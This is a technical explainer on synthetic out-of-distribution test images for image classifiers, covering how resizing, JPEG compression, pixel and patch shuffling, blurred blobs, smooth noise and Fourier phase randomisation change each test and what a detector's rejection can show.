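Software often resizes a saved image before it reaches the first layer of the network. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so loading software usually shrinks them to a fixed input size such as 224 by 224. One way to shrink an image by a factor of $k$ is to replace each block of $k$ by $k$ pixels with its average.

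The average of $m$ independent values has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. A block contains $k^2$ pixels, so the standard deviation after shrinking is

$$\sigma_k = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

The mean stays at 0.5, and the image fades towards mid-grey. A photograph loses much less contrast because its neighbouring pixels are already similar, so averaging them changes little. The last column of the table gives the estimated loss for a photograph 512 pixels wide, based on Field's rule that each doubling of frequency holds about the same total power. Such an image spans about eight doublings of frequency, and each halving of its size removes one.

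| Shrinking factor | Uniform noise, standard deviation | Binary noise, standard deviation | Contrast kept by noise | Contrast kept by a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.500 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.250 | 50% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.125 | 25% | 87% |
| 8 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 13% | 79% |

Averaging also removes the difference between the types of noise because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values follow a bell curve almost regardless of the original distribution. Uniform noise shrunk by a factor of 4 is practically Gaussian, with a σ of 0.072, close to one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' faint settings. Binary noise shrunk by the same factor can take 17 values per channel instead of two, and its histogram is already bell-shaped.

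Noise drawn at the input size and noise drawn larger and then shrunk are therefore different tests, even if they are otherwise identical. Uniform noise drawn at 224 by 224 reaches the network as harsh static, but if it is drawn at 896 by 896 and averaged down to 224 by 224, the network receives a grey image with 95% of its values between 0.36 and 0.64. A network that has low confidence on the first image may not have low confidence on the second.

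The effect on the noise also depends on the shrinking method. A common smooth filter averages over a window about twice as wide as the block, giving more weight to pixels near the centre. For large factors, it divides the standard deviation by about $1.5k$ instead of $k$. Because its windows overlap, adjacent output pixels have a correlation of about 0.25. Some software instead interpolates between the few pixels nearest each sampling point. At a factor of 4, this can mean averaging only the middle 2 by 2 pixels of each block, which halves the contrast instead of quartering it. Picking a single pixel from each block leaves the noise unchanged.

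Enlarging a noise image has the opposite effect on its spectrum. An 8 by 8 noise image enlarged to 256 by 256 becomes a grid of coloured patches, each 32 pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, randomise the resolution and contrast of their noise images as well as the pixel values. Their set tests a wider range of inputs than noise at one scale, but its single average score can hide a failure at a particular scale.

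Bitterwolf and colleagues give their noise images the sizes of random ImageNet files, so the noise goes through the same resizing as the photographs. This is realistic, but it makes the strength of the noise depend on the network's input size. Some of the networks they test take 224 by 224 inputs and others take 384 by 384. A 500 by 375 noise image shrinks considerably for the smaller input and hardly at all for the larger, so the noise is weaker in the smaller input. This could account for part of any difference between the networks' scores.

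### Noise inside the network

Many networks also average or pool values between layers, but their convolutional layers can either weaken or strengthen the noise, depending on the weights they use to sum neighbouring values. A filter that gives nine pixels equal weights of 1/9 cuts the standard deviation of noise to a third. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, as a simple edge detector does, raises the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to 0.41 for uniform noise. The same filter returns almost zero over most of a photograph, where neighbouring pixels are similar.

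Networks usually apply a ReLU after such a filter, which sets negative results to zero. The differences in noise are positive and negative equally often, so the average after the ReLU is half the mean absolute difference between neighbouring pixels: 1/6 for uniform noise, 1/4 for binary noise and 0.028 for Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.05. Averaging over a large area then gives nearly this value everywhere in the image, whereas plain grey gives zero. Pooling therefore removes the individual specks but keeps a measure of their strength, which later layers can use to distinguish noise from a blank image.

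Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, makes raw noise brighter instead of greyer. The largest of four uniform values averages 0.8, and the largest of sixteen averages 0.94. In binary noise, about 15 out of 16 blocks of 2 by 2 contain at least one 1, so the pooled image is almost entirely 1s.

### JPEG compression

Most ImageNet photographs are JPEG files. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice in photographs, and fine detail is most of what noise contains. The format first separates brightness from colour. Brightness is a weighted average of the channels,

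$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

and two further numbers record how the pixel's colour departs from grey. Encoders commonly store these colour numbers only once for each block of 2 by 2 pixels, using their average, but keep the brightness of every pixel.

For noise, this step alone is a drastic change. If the decoder repeats the averaged colour across the block, the new red value of a pixel is

$$R' = \bar{R} + (Y - \bar{Y})$$

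where the bars denote averages over the block. Green and blue follow the same pattern with $\bar{G}$ and $\bar{B}$. The second term is the same for all three channels, so they now rise and fall together. With independent channels of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $Y$ is $0.447\sigma^2$, and three quarters of it remains after subtracting the block average. That gives a shared variance of $0.335\sigma^2$. The block average adds $0.25\sigma^2$ that the channels do not share, and the correlation between any two channels becomes

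$$\frac{0.335}{0.335 + 0.25} = 0.57$$

The correlation was zero before compression. The standard deviation falls by 23%, ignoring any clipping. Binary noise is no longer binary, because the formula produces values between 0 and 1 and some outside that range.

JPEG then cuts each stored channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for finer patterns. Strengths smaller than half a step become zero. At a quality setting of 75, a common default, the steps for brightness in the usual tables run from 5 to 61 on the scale from 0 to 255.

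The effect depends on the strength of the noise. Because noise has a flat spectrum, all 64 patterns have the same typical strength, which equals the standard deviation of the brightness. For uniform noise this is about 49, and each pattern is more likely to keep a nonzero value than to round to zero. For Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.05 it is only 8.5, and about three quarters of the patterns are more likely than not to round to zero. The patterns that remain are mostly coarse, so the decoded image has soft mottling instead of fine grain, and its spectrum slopes downwards somewhat like that of a photograph. Even uniform noise loses much of its colour variation. Most colour patterns have a rounding step of 50 and a typical strength of about 23, so roughly 70% of their values round to zero.

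Saving noise as PNG, a lossless format, preserves its exact pixel values but leaves it without the traces of JPEG compression found in the photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues match ImageNet's file formats as well as its image sizes, so their noise goes through the same kind of processing as the photographs. JPEG compression is lossy, however, so their saved "Rademacher noise" may contain values other than 0 and 1.

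Publishing the finished files removes much of the ambiguity. The *NINCO* repository, which holds the code and data for Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's paper, contains 400 images for each unit test and the notebook that generates them. Everyone who uses these files starts from the same random values and compression. Resizing still varies with the network, so testers comparing several networks should also measure the noise's standard deviation and the correlation between neighbouring pixels at each network's input.

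## Pixel permutation

Pixel noise differs from photographs in both its colours and their arrangement, so a detector that rejects it may be responding to either. Pixel permutation changes only the arrangement, by moving the pixels of a real photograph to random positions while keeping each pixel's red, green and blue values together. Bitterwolf and colleagues start from a random photograph in ImageNet's validation set and specify "no remixing of colours". The result looks like static in the original colours, so a photograph of a forest becomes green and brown specks.

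### What the shuffle keeps and what it destroys

Shuffling an image's pixels changes where each colour appears but preserves the joint colour histogram, which counts the pixels with each combination of red, green and blue values. Everything that depends only on this histogram also stays the same, including the mean colour, the contrast of each channel and the correlation between channels.

The total power of the image's waves also stays the same, but the shuffle spreads it evenly. For a channel with $N$ pixels and standard deviation $s$, the expected power at every frequency except zero is

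$$\mathbb{E}\,|F(f)|^2 = \frac{N^2 s^2}{N-1} \approx N s^2$$

Shuffling an image's pixels gives it the flat spectrum of pixel noise. In a photograph 512 pixels wide that follows Field's rule, about one eighth of the variation is between half the maximum spatial frequency and the maximum. Shuffling raises that share to about three quarters.

The correlation between neighbours disappears too. Let $x$ and $y$ be the values of two adjacent pixels in one channel of the original, and let $r$ be their correlation. The expected squared difference between them is

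$$\mathbb{E}\,(x-y)^2 = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$$

After shuffling, adjacent positions hold two pixels picked at random from the whole photograph. Their correlation is practically zero, and their expected squared difference is about $2s^2$. The exact value is $2s^2 N/(N-1)$, because no pixel can be its own neighbour. Shuffling therefore multiplies the expected squared difference by $1/(1-r)$, which is 20 when $r$ is 0.95.

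For a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, shuffling raises the mean squared difference from 0.00625 to 0.125. Uniform noise has a value of 0.167, so by this measure the shuffled photograph is three quarters as rough.

Shuffling pixels replaces edges with jumps in brightness that don't mark the boundary of anything. Suppose a row of eight pixels has four dark pixels (0) followed by four bright ones (1). Only one of the seven neighbouring pairs differs, and that pair is the edge. After a shuffle, each pixel's neighbour is equally likely to be any of the other seven, four of which have the opposite value, so on average four of the seven pairs differ.

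### What a rejection can show

If a detector accepts a photograph but rejects a shuffled copy, unusual colours cannot be the reason. Shuffling removes the sloping spectrum, the similarity between neighbouring pixels, the edges and the objects, and the loss of any of these could explain the rejection. For example, a score that only measured differences between neighbouring pixels would separate most photographs from their shuffled copies.

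The colours also match only at the level of single pixels, and ordinary image processing can spoil even that match:

- **Shrinking:** Averaging a photograph of blue sky above a green field leaves a blue area and a green area. Averaging the shuffled copy blends the two colours everywhere, and the image fades towards its mean colour just as pixel noise fades towards grey.
- **JPEG compression:** In a shuffled image, the format's colour averaging blends unrelated pixels, so saving the file remixes the colours that the recipe kept together.
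- **Cropping:** Krumpl and colleagues resize images to 256 by 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224, which discards 23% of the area. In a photograph, the discarded part is the border. In an image shuffled beforehand, border pixels are scattered throughout, and many of them end up in the crop.

A tester can avoid all three problems by resizing and cropping the photograph first, then shuffling its pixels just before it enters the network. The test no longer simulates an image file arriving from outside, but the two inputs it compares have identical colours.

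### One fixed permutation for all images

The usual OOD test draws a new permutation for every image. A program could instead apply one fixed permutation to all of them, so that, for example, the first position always receives the centre pixel and the second always receives the top-left pixel. Each picture would look just as scrambled, but anyone with the full list of positions could restore every photograph.

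A network can learn from such images without having the list. Suppose its first layer computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, $w^{\top}x$, and let $P$ be the matrix that performs the shuffle. Shuffling the weights in the same way gives the same sum:

$$(Pw)^{\top}(Px) = w^{\top}P^{\top}Px = w^{\top}x$$

A network whose first layer connects freely to every pixel can therefore learn equally well from either version, but a convolutional network can't, because its filters combine only nearby pixels.

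*MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network that cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and combines them with fully connected layers. The paper compares Mixer with ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, after training both on JFT-300M, a very large collection of labelled images. In one version of the training data, the patches were reordered and the pixels within each patch were shuffled, in the same way for every image. Each network was evaluated by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on its features with five examples per class. The shuffling made no difference to Mixer, but ResNet50's accuracy dropped significantly.

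Mixer can compensate for this shuffle by reordering its weights, as in the equation above, but not for a shuffle across the whole image. It applies the same first-layer weights to every patch, and reordering them cannot bring back pixels that have moved to other patches.

*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) varies the amount of shuffling. It uses a vision transformer, which also splits an image into patches but learns which of them to combine. Before training on ImageNet, it swaps a chosen number of pixel pairs, using the same swaps for all training and test images. Accuracy fell only slowly up to about 10,000 pairs, which contain 40% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image if they do not overlap. The paper still calls pixel permutation "highly destructive", and the pixel swaps reduced accuracy far more than swapping the labels that mark where each patch belongs.

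A partial shuffle is a poor OOD test. With 60% of the pixels still in place, a person could recognise many photographs, and a classifier might too.

For a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, it makes little difference whether all images are shuffled with the same permutation or each gets a new one, because any single shuffled image looks equally random. The choice matters if a detector trains on shuffled images. It could learn the fixed permutation and then fail on others, so a new permutation for each image is safer.

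### Shuffling the channels separately

Some code shuffles the pixels in the red, green and blue channels independently. This keeps the histogram of each channel but not the joint histogram, and it reduces the correlation between channels to about zero. The formula for neighbouring pixels also applies to pairs of channels. If two channels have the same mean and standard deviation and a correlation of 0.95 before shuffling, the mean squared difference between their values rises twentyfold, which makes the colours far more saturated.

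In the extreme case, a picture that is half pure black and half pure white becomes practically binary noise, with eight colours that each cover about an eighth of the image. A detector can again use colour to reject the image, so the test loses its main advantage over pixel noise.

The "channel permutation" in Krumpl and colleagues' benchmark exchanges whole channels but, unlike pixel permutation, leaves every pixel in place, so the recoloured almonds are still recognisable.

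### Shuffling patches

A jigsaw shuffle cuts the photograph into square patches and rearranges them. Everything inside a patch stays intact, including texture, short edges and small objects. Only the pixels along the cuts get new neighbours. If the cuts separate a share $q$ of the neighbouring pairs, the expected squared difference becomes roughly

$$2s^2\,\big[(1-q)(1-r) + q\big]$$

The table gives estimates for a 224 by 224 image with $r = 0.95$.

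| Patch width in pixels | Number of patches | Neighbouring pairs separated | Squared neighbour difference compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.1 times |
| 56 | 16 | 1.3% | 1.3 times |
| 28 | 64 | 3.1% | 1.6 times |
| 16 | 196 | 5.8% | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 3,136 | 24.7% | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 50,176 | 100% | 20 times |

Even with 196 patches, the image is much closer to a photograph than to static by this measure. But the cuts add a regular grid of straight edges that photographs lack, and a detector could pick up on that.

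A jigsaw shuffle may also leave a known object whole. A 28 by 28 pixel object placed at random in a 224 by 224 image cut into 56-pixel patches has about a one in three chance of falling entirely inside one patch. Objects that the cuts divide may still be recognisable from their parts, as a dog is from its face. For classes that are nearly pure texture, such as "honeycomb", a single patch can be enough to identify them.

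For transformers, the position of the cuts matters too. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) makes the width of the shuffled pieces a multiple of the network's patch width, so the network receives intact patches in a different order. If the pieces did not line up with the network's patches, some cuts would fall inside patches, making the test harsher for the same number of pieces.

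### How well networks classify patch-shuffled images

Some experiments on patch-shuffled images train the network on them, while others only test it on them. If the network has trained on them, its accuracy shows how much class information it can learn to extract. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) trained a convolutional network on shuffled images of 32 by 32 pixels, using patches of various sizes. Accuracy fell considerably even with 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

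Transformers can adapt better than convolutional networks to a consistent rearrangement. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) rearranged CIFAR-100 images in blocks 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide, then trained a transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on them. A transformer learns a code for each patch position. After it was trained on the shuffled images, the similarities between its codes reflected the new layout, which shows it had learned which scattered positions belonged together.

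Tests on networks trained on intact photographs are more relevant to OOD detection, because they show how much an ordinary classifier can recognise in a shuffled picture. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) used 4, 16, 64 and 196 patches, as in the first four rows of the table. It compared two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, one with ordinary training and one trained with Patch Mixing, which pastes patches from other images into each training picture. The performance gap between them widened as the patches got smaller and eventually exceeded 20%. Even on the finest grids, the ConvNeXt with Patch Mixing performed almost the same as Swin, a transformer trained without Patch Mixing.

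The same shuffled images can therefore be much easier for one network than for another of the same design. Patch Mixing probably helps because it trains a network to use each patch without relying on its surroundings. This is useful when an object is partly hidden, but it may also leave the network confident when an object's parts are in the wrong places.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which photographs have the textures of paintings. Local texture is therefore a poor guide to the class, and the networks must rely more on shape. Shuffling patches of ordinary ImageNet images reduced the accuracy of these transformers about as much as that of a ResNet50 with the same training. The smaller transformer was similar in size to the ResNet50, with 22 million parameters compared with 25 million. This is some evidence that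 sensitivity to shuffling depends on which features a network learns to use in training, as well as on the type of network.

These results make jigsaw images unsuitable as a pass-or-fail OOD test. If a classifier recognises a dog's face in one patch, accepting the image is arguably correct, since the strict definition of OOD requires that no known class appear anywhere in the image. Jigsaw images are better suited to measuring how much a score depends on global layout, for example by plotting the score against patch width. Full pixel permutation is the extreme case, where each patch is one pixel wide.

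### How the source images shape the test

Shuffling an image's pixels does not change the spread of their values, so a low-contrast photograph stays low-contrast. If a photograph of a snowfield has a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a neighbour correlation of 0.95, shuffling raises the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels twentyfold. But the typical difference only rises from about 1.6 to 7 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so the result is a pale image with a faint grain. A perfectly uniform image does not change. A detector that accepts such images may therefore have a problem with plain images rather than shuffled ones.

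Close-ups of gravel or sand cause a different problem because their neighbouring pixels already differ a lot. If the correlation between neighbouring pixels is 0.3, shuffling raises their squared difference by only a factor of 1.4.

Shuffling the pixels of a dark photograph with a small bright object produces sparse speckle. For example, a white square of 32 by 32 pixels on a black background of 224 by 224 covers 2% of the image. After the shuffle, about 85% of the white pixels have no white pixel next to them, even diagonally. The mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels is about a quarter of that of uniform noise, and averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels leaves the image almost black. A network that shrinks or pools its input early may therefore respond much as it would to an all-black image.

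A tester can record the standard deviation of each source photograph's pixel values and report results separately for low-contrast and high-contrast images, because a single average could hide a complete failure on either group.

Handwritten digits are bright strokes on black, so all shuffled MNIST images are speckle of this kind. They were among the first shuffled images used in OOD research. Bitterwolf and colleagues credit the pixel-permutation test to a 2019 conference paper by Hein and colleagues. Hein and colleagues blurred their shuffled images and combined the results with those for blurred random noise, so one cannot tell from their figures how a classifier responds to plain shuffled pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues test the unblurred images separately.

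Bitterwolf and colleagues made their 400 images from random validation photographs, so most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are not represented. This matters if some classes have distinctive colours, because a classifier might still favour "strawberry" for an image of red and green specks. A tester could modify their published notebook to draw the same number of photographs from every class.

The source photographs should also come from the classifier's own ID data, or the detector can again use colour as a cue. Krumpl and colleagues adopt Bitterwolf and colleagues' settings, which specify ImageNet photographs, but they train their own classifiers on images of food items against a uniform blue background. A shuffled ImageNet photograph would contain colours that these classifiers rarely or never saw in training, and a detector could reject it for that reason alone. A shuffled almond photograph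 would be mostly blue pixels with scattered brown ones, which matches the training colours. Krumpl and colleagues say they used ID images for their channel swaps, but they do not say which photographs they used for the pixel shuffle.

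## Random blobs and smoothed noise

Pixel noise and shuffled photographs both have uncorrelated neighbouring pixels, and a detector can reject either for that reason alone. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar without adding an object. Random blobs, smooth noise and smoothed pixel permutations are all made by blurring, but they differ in the steps before and after the blur.

### The blob recipe

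Hendrycks and colleagues introduced blobs as a test for outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated photographs. They describe the images only as "amorphous shapes with definite edges". Dadalto, in *Dataset Card for Blobs for OOD Detection*, offers a ready-made set under their names and refers readers to their paper for details. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a recipe with numbers:

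1. Set each colour value of each pixel to 1 with a probability of 70%, and otherwise to 0.
2. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter whose width σ is 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4 pixels, chosen at random for each image.
3. Set every value below 0.75 to 0.

The first step produces binary noise with more 1s than 0s. The Gaussian filter then replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Adjacent pixels now average almost the same values, so they end up alike. At a distance of $d$ pixels, the correlation is

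$$r(d) = e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}$$

After the blur, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89 with σ = 1.5 and 0.98 with σ = 4. The image becomes a cloudy pattern with values close to 0.7, the average of the original noise.

The third step turns the clouds into shapes by setting values below 0.75 to 0. A place that happened to draw more 1s than usual might have a value of 0.78, which the step keeps, while a value of 0.72 becomes 0. With σ = 4, neighbouring values typically differ by less than 0.01 before this step. Afterwards, they differ by at least 0.75 wherever a blob meets the black background. Values inside a blob are unchanged, so its interior is nearly flat.

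### How the blur width changes the coverage

The threshold is fixed, but the spread of the blurred values depends on σ. If the original values are independent with standard deviation $s$, and the filter's weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the variance after blurring is

$$s^2 \sum_i w_i^2 \approx \frac{s^2}{4\pi\sigma^2}$$

Values that are 1 with a probability of 0.7 have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With σ = 1.5, the blur divides the variance by about 28, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.086. The threshold is 0.05 above the average, or 0.58 standard deviations. The blurred values roughly follow a bell curve, so about 28% of them exceed the threshold. With σ = 4, the standard deviation is 0.032, the threshold is 1.55 standard deviations above the average, and about 6% of the values exceed it.

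The table gives the results for all six widths, assuming that the filter treats red, green and blue separately.

| Blur width σ | Standard deviation after blurring | Share of each channel that survives | Share of pixels that are not black | Average brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.086 | 28% | 63% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 22% | 52% | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.052 | 17% | 42% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 12% | 33% | 0.09 |
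| 3.5 | 0.037 | 9% | 24% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 6% | 17% | 0.05 |

A wider blur therefore makes the blobs larger and the image much darker. If a detector accepts more of the images with σ = 4, the reason may be that they are closer to plain black, not that their blobs are larger. A tester who wants to vary only the size can set the threshold separately for each channel, for instance at the value that 20% of its pixels exceed.

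The number of blobs also depends on the image size. For a fairly high threshold, a standard formula for smooth random surfaces gives the expected number of blobs per pixel in one channel as

$$\frac{z\, e^{-z^2/2}}{2\sigma^2 (2\pi)^{3/2}}$$

where $z$ is the distance from the average to the threshold in standard deviations. With σ = 4, a typical ImageNet file of 500 by 375 pixels has about 170 blobs per channel, each about 9 pixels across. The whole image looks like confetti. A CIFAR-sized image of 32 by 32 pixels has about one blob per channel, and that blob is more than a quarter of the image's width. The same recipe thus makes a fine pattern at one size and a few large shapes at the other.

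### Colour or grey

Neither paper's description specifies whether the filter also runs across the colour channels. Programs usually store a colour image as a block of numbers with three axes: height, width and colour. The standard Gaussian filter in the Python library SciPy blurs along every axis by default, which blends red, green and blue values as well as neighbouring pixels.

With separate channels, most blobs are strongly coloured. At σ = 4, about 94% of non-black pixels have only one nonzero channel, so they are pure red, green or blue. Blending makes the three channels similar, so the blobs become nearly grey.

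Blending also reduces the coverage, because it averages three times as many independent values. If the filter mixed the channels completely, the standard deviation would fall by a further factor of $\sqrt{3}$. The share of pixels that are not black would then be 16% instead of 63% at σ = 1.5, and 0.4% instead of 17% at σ = 4. An image of the second kind is black apart from a few grey specks, and it mostly repeats the test with plain black images. (A filter of these widths mixes the channels heavily but not completely, and the exact figures depend on how the software handles the ends of the colour axis.)

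Looking at the images can settle whether the blobs are coloured or grey. Anyone who reimplements the method from its written description should compare the output with the files that Bitterwolf and colleagues published, and also measure the coverage.

### Smooth noise

To make smooth noise, the program draws uniform noise, blurs it and stretches the contrast so that the darkest value anywhere in the image becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1. It skips the threshold step used for blobs. Bitterwolf and colleagues use much wider filters for smooth noise than for blobs, with σ chosen from 10, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 85 pixels.

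Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.289. Blurring it with σ = 10 reduces this to 0.008, or about two steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and blurring it with σ = 85 reduces it to about a quarter of one step. The program therefore has to stretch the values before it rounds them to whole steps, or the image would be almost plain grey. The stretch multiplies the contrast by about 20 for σ = 10 and by several hundred for σ = 85.

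The blur width changes the look of these images even more than it does for blobs. Dividing the area of a 500 by 375 image by $4\pi\sigma^2$ gives a rough count of its independent patches, which is 150 for σ = 10 and 2 for σ = 85. The image looks like soft coloured clouds at σ = 10 and is closer to a colour gradient at σ = 85.

Bitterwolf and colleagues add two variants. "Smooth noise+" stretches each colour channel to the full range separately, which guarantees strong variation in all three. "Smooth color" picks a random colour and varies each channel around it, so that about 95% of the channel's values lie within a distance δ of the chosen value, where δ is between 0.1 and 0.3. This variant is useful because a full range from 0 to 1 is itself unusual in a picture without detail, and a detector could respond to that.

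Blending the colour channels by mistake would make ordinary smooth noise nearly grey, as it does with blobs, but the stretch would restore the contrast.

### Smoothed pixel permutations

The third generator shuffles the pixels of an ImageNet photograph and blurs the result, with σ between 1 and 8 pixels. Unlike Hein and colleagues, Bitterwolf and colleagues do not stretch the contrast afterwards, so a wider blur leaves the image with less contrast.

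If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, or 64 on the scale from 0 to 255, shuffling and blurring reduce it to 18 with σ = 1, 9 with σ = 2 and about 2 with σ = 8. A picture of a forest becomes a mottled green-brown surface with the narrowest blur and an almost plain green-brown one with the widest. A high error rate on this test could therefore come largely from the nearly plain images, which could be checked by reporting results separately for each σ.

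The blur also preserves the correlation between the photograph's colour channels, because it shrinks the variation in each channel and the variation they share by the same factor. In most photographs that correlation is high, so the mottling consists of lighter and darker versions of similar colours. Smooth noise and blobs with independent channels contain unrelated hues.

### Spectrum, edges, histogram and file size

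A Gaussian blur multiplies the power at a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

This falls much faster than the spectrum of a photograph. With σ = 10, a wave with 25 cycles across a 500-pixel image keeps about one twenty-thousandth of its power, and a wave with 50 cycles keeps practically none. In a photograph, by Field's rule, the second wave would have a quarter of the power of the first. Smooth noise is therefore as unlike a photograph as pixel noise is, but because it has too little fine detail rather than too much.

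Thresholding restores fine detail to blob images, because a sharp edge contains waves of every frequency. For shapes with sharp outlines, power falls as about one over the frequency cubed at wavelengths much shorter than the size of the shapes. Doubling the frequency then cuts the power to an eighth, compared with a quarter in a typical photograph. Of the three generators, blobs come closest to a photograph's spectrum at high frequencies.

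| Property | Blobs | Smooth noise | Smoothed permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | Some, from the outlines | Almost none | Little, and less as σ grows |
| Edges | Sharp and closed | None | None |
| Histogram | A spike at 0, a gap up to 0.75 and a narrow band above it | Spread from 0 to 1 | A narrow hump around the photograph's average colour |
| Lossless file size | Small, since black areas cost almost nothing | Fairly small, since neighbours differ by a few steps | Shrinks as σ grows |

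The weak point of the blob recipe is its histogram. A finished blob image has no pixel values between 0 and 0.75, except those that resizing or JPEG compression creates along the outlines. A program could use this gap to identify most blob images without analysing their shapes.

How compressible an image is depends on the compressor. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its predictions determine how many bits an image takes to encode. Blobs needed more bits than a test photograph in 93% of pairs, although a general format such as PNG should store their black areas in very few bits. Sharp patches on a black background are simple, but they are improbable under a model trained on photographs. Binary noise needed more bits than a photograph in only 44% of pairs.

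### Why removing fine detail changes the test

A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour responds strongly to pixel noise but hardly at all to smooth noise. For noise smoothed with σ = 10, the standard deviation of the filter's output is about 0.01, similar to the value for a clear sky or an out-of-focus background. Many ordinary photographs contain large areas that a small filter could not distinguish from smooth noise.

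A detector can reject pixel noise by its texture, which photographs hardly ever contain. In smooth noise, each small area looks normal, but the picture as a whole is odd because nothing in it is sharp. The network has to combine information from the whole image to detect this, unless the colours are strange enough for it to reject the image on colour alone.

A detector can do much better on one kind of test image than on another, so one kind can't replace the other. Bitterwolf and colleagues give two examples. With MSP as the score, EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, wrongly accepted no binary noise and 1% of blobs, but 10% of smooth noise and 52% of smoothed permutations. With ViM as the score, ConvNeXt without such pretraining accepted all of the binary noise and 25% of the smooth noise.

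Smooth noise also changes less under image processing. With σ = 10, it keeps over 99% of its contrast when shrunk by a factor of 2, because the averaged pixels were already similar. Two networks with different input sizes therefore receive nearly the same image. Blobs are less robust, since shrinking softens their outlines and can blend small blobs into the background.

### Do blobs show anything?

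Unlike static, blobs have outlines, and people readily see animals and faces in clouds and stains. A viewer might take a few rounded patches on black for cells under a microscope, jellyfish or a distant animal. If a classifier labels such an image "jellyfish", a critic of the test could call the label reasonable.

Accepting a blob image that resembles an object is still an error under the strict definition of OOD, whatever label the classifier gives it, because a program that thresholds blurred noise has put no object in the image. A person can see a rabbit in a cloud and still know that it is a cloud. Similarly, a detector can reject an image for which the classifier ranks "jellyfish" first, if the detection score falls below the threshold.

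This defence is weaker for classes that are little more than a texture. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues removed the categories "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled" from a set of texture photographs because each overlaps with an ImageNet class. Those photographs may show real bubbles, which blob images do not, but a classifier that learned "bubble" mainly from round outlines has little basis for telling the photographs from the blobs.

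Blobs would be a bad test for some classifiers. Fluorescence microscopes produce pictures of stained cells on a black background, often with a different stain in each colour channel, so a network trained to classify such cells could receive a blob image that an expert would also hesitate over. Image size also matters, since one large shape in a 32 by 32 image is easier to mistake for an object than hundreds of specks in a larger image.

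Hendrycks and colleagues tested a classifier trained to recognise digits in photographed house numbers on a set of photographed characters. They first removed the digits and letters such as "O" and "l", which can look like numbers. A round blob can also look like a zero, but they report no similar check of the blobs. Bitterwolf and colleagues also describe no test of whether people see anything in the synthetic images.

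An easy test would be to show viewers each blob image with two labels, the classifier's answer for that image and its answer for another blob image, and ask which fits better. This is fairer than asking whether an image looks like a jellyfish, because that question suggests the answer, as Nguyen and colleagues noticed with their evolved patterns. If the classifier is responding to nothing that people can see, viewers will choose its answer for that image about half the time. With one judgement for each of 400 images, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be strong evidence of a visible resemblance.

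Without viewers, a tester can still list the labels that the classifier gives to the blob images a detector accepts. If the labels are scattered over unrelated classes, such as "minivan" and "teapot", it is unlikely that the detector accepted the images because they resemble those classes. If most of the labels are "jellyfish" or "bubble", the tester should look at those images before counting them as failures.

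## Fourier phase randomisation

Pixel noise has far more fine detail than a photograph and smooth noise has far less, so a detector can reject either by its power spectrum. Fourier phase randomisation removes that cue by keeping the strength of every wave that makes up a photograph and shifting each one to a random position. The result usually looks like mottled cloud, with no objects in it.

### Shifting the waves

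For each frequency $f$, the Fourier transform of an image gives a complex number, which has a size and an angle:

$$F(f) = A(f)\,e^{i\varphi(f)}$$

The size $A(f)$ is the amplitude, or strength, of the wave, and its square is the power. The angle $\varphi(f)$ is the phase. The program adds a random angle $\theta(f)$ to each phase and inverts the transform to get the new pixel values:

$$y_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_f A(f)\,e^{i[\varphi(f)+\theta(f)]}\,e^{2\pi i f\cdot n}$$

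If every angle between −180° and 180° is equally likely, the new phase of a wave is unrelated to the old one.

The angles can't all be independent, because pixel values have to be real numbers. Each wave has two entries in the transform, at $f$ and at $-f$. In a real image these entries have equal amplitudes and opposite phases, so their imaginary parts cancel. To preserve this symmetry, the program has to use opposite shifts:

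$$\theta(-f) = -\theta(f)$$

A few frequencies are their own partners, and their angles can only be 0° or 180°. One of them is the zero frequency, which holds the sum of all pixel values. Its angle must be 0°, because 180° would change the sign of the mean. A 224 by 224 image has four such frequencies, and the rest form 25,086 pairs, each with one free angle.

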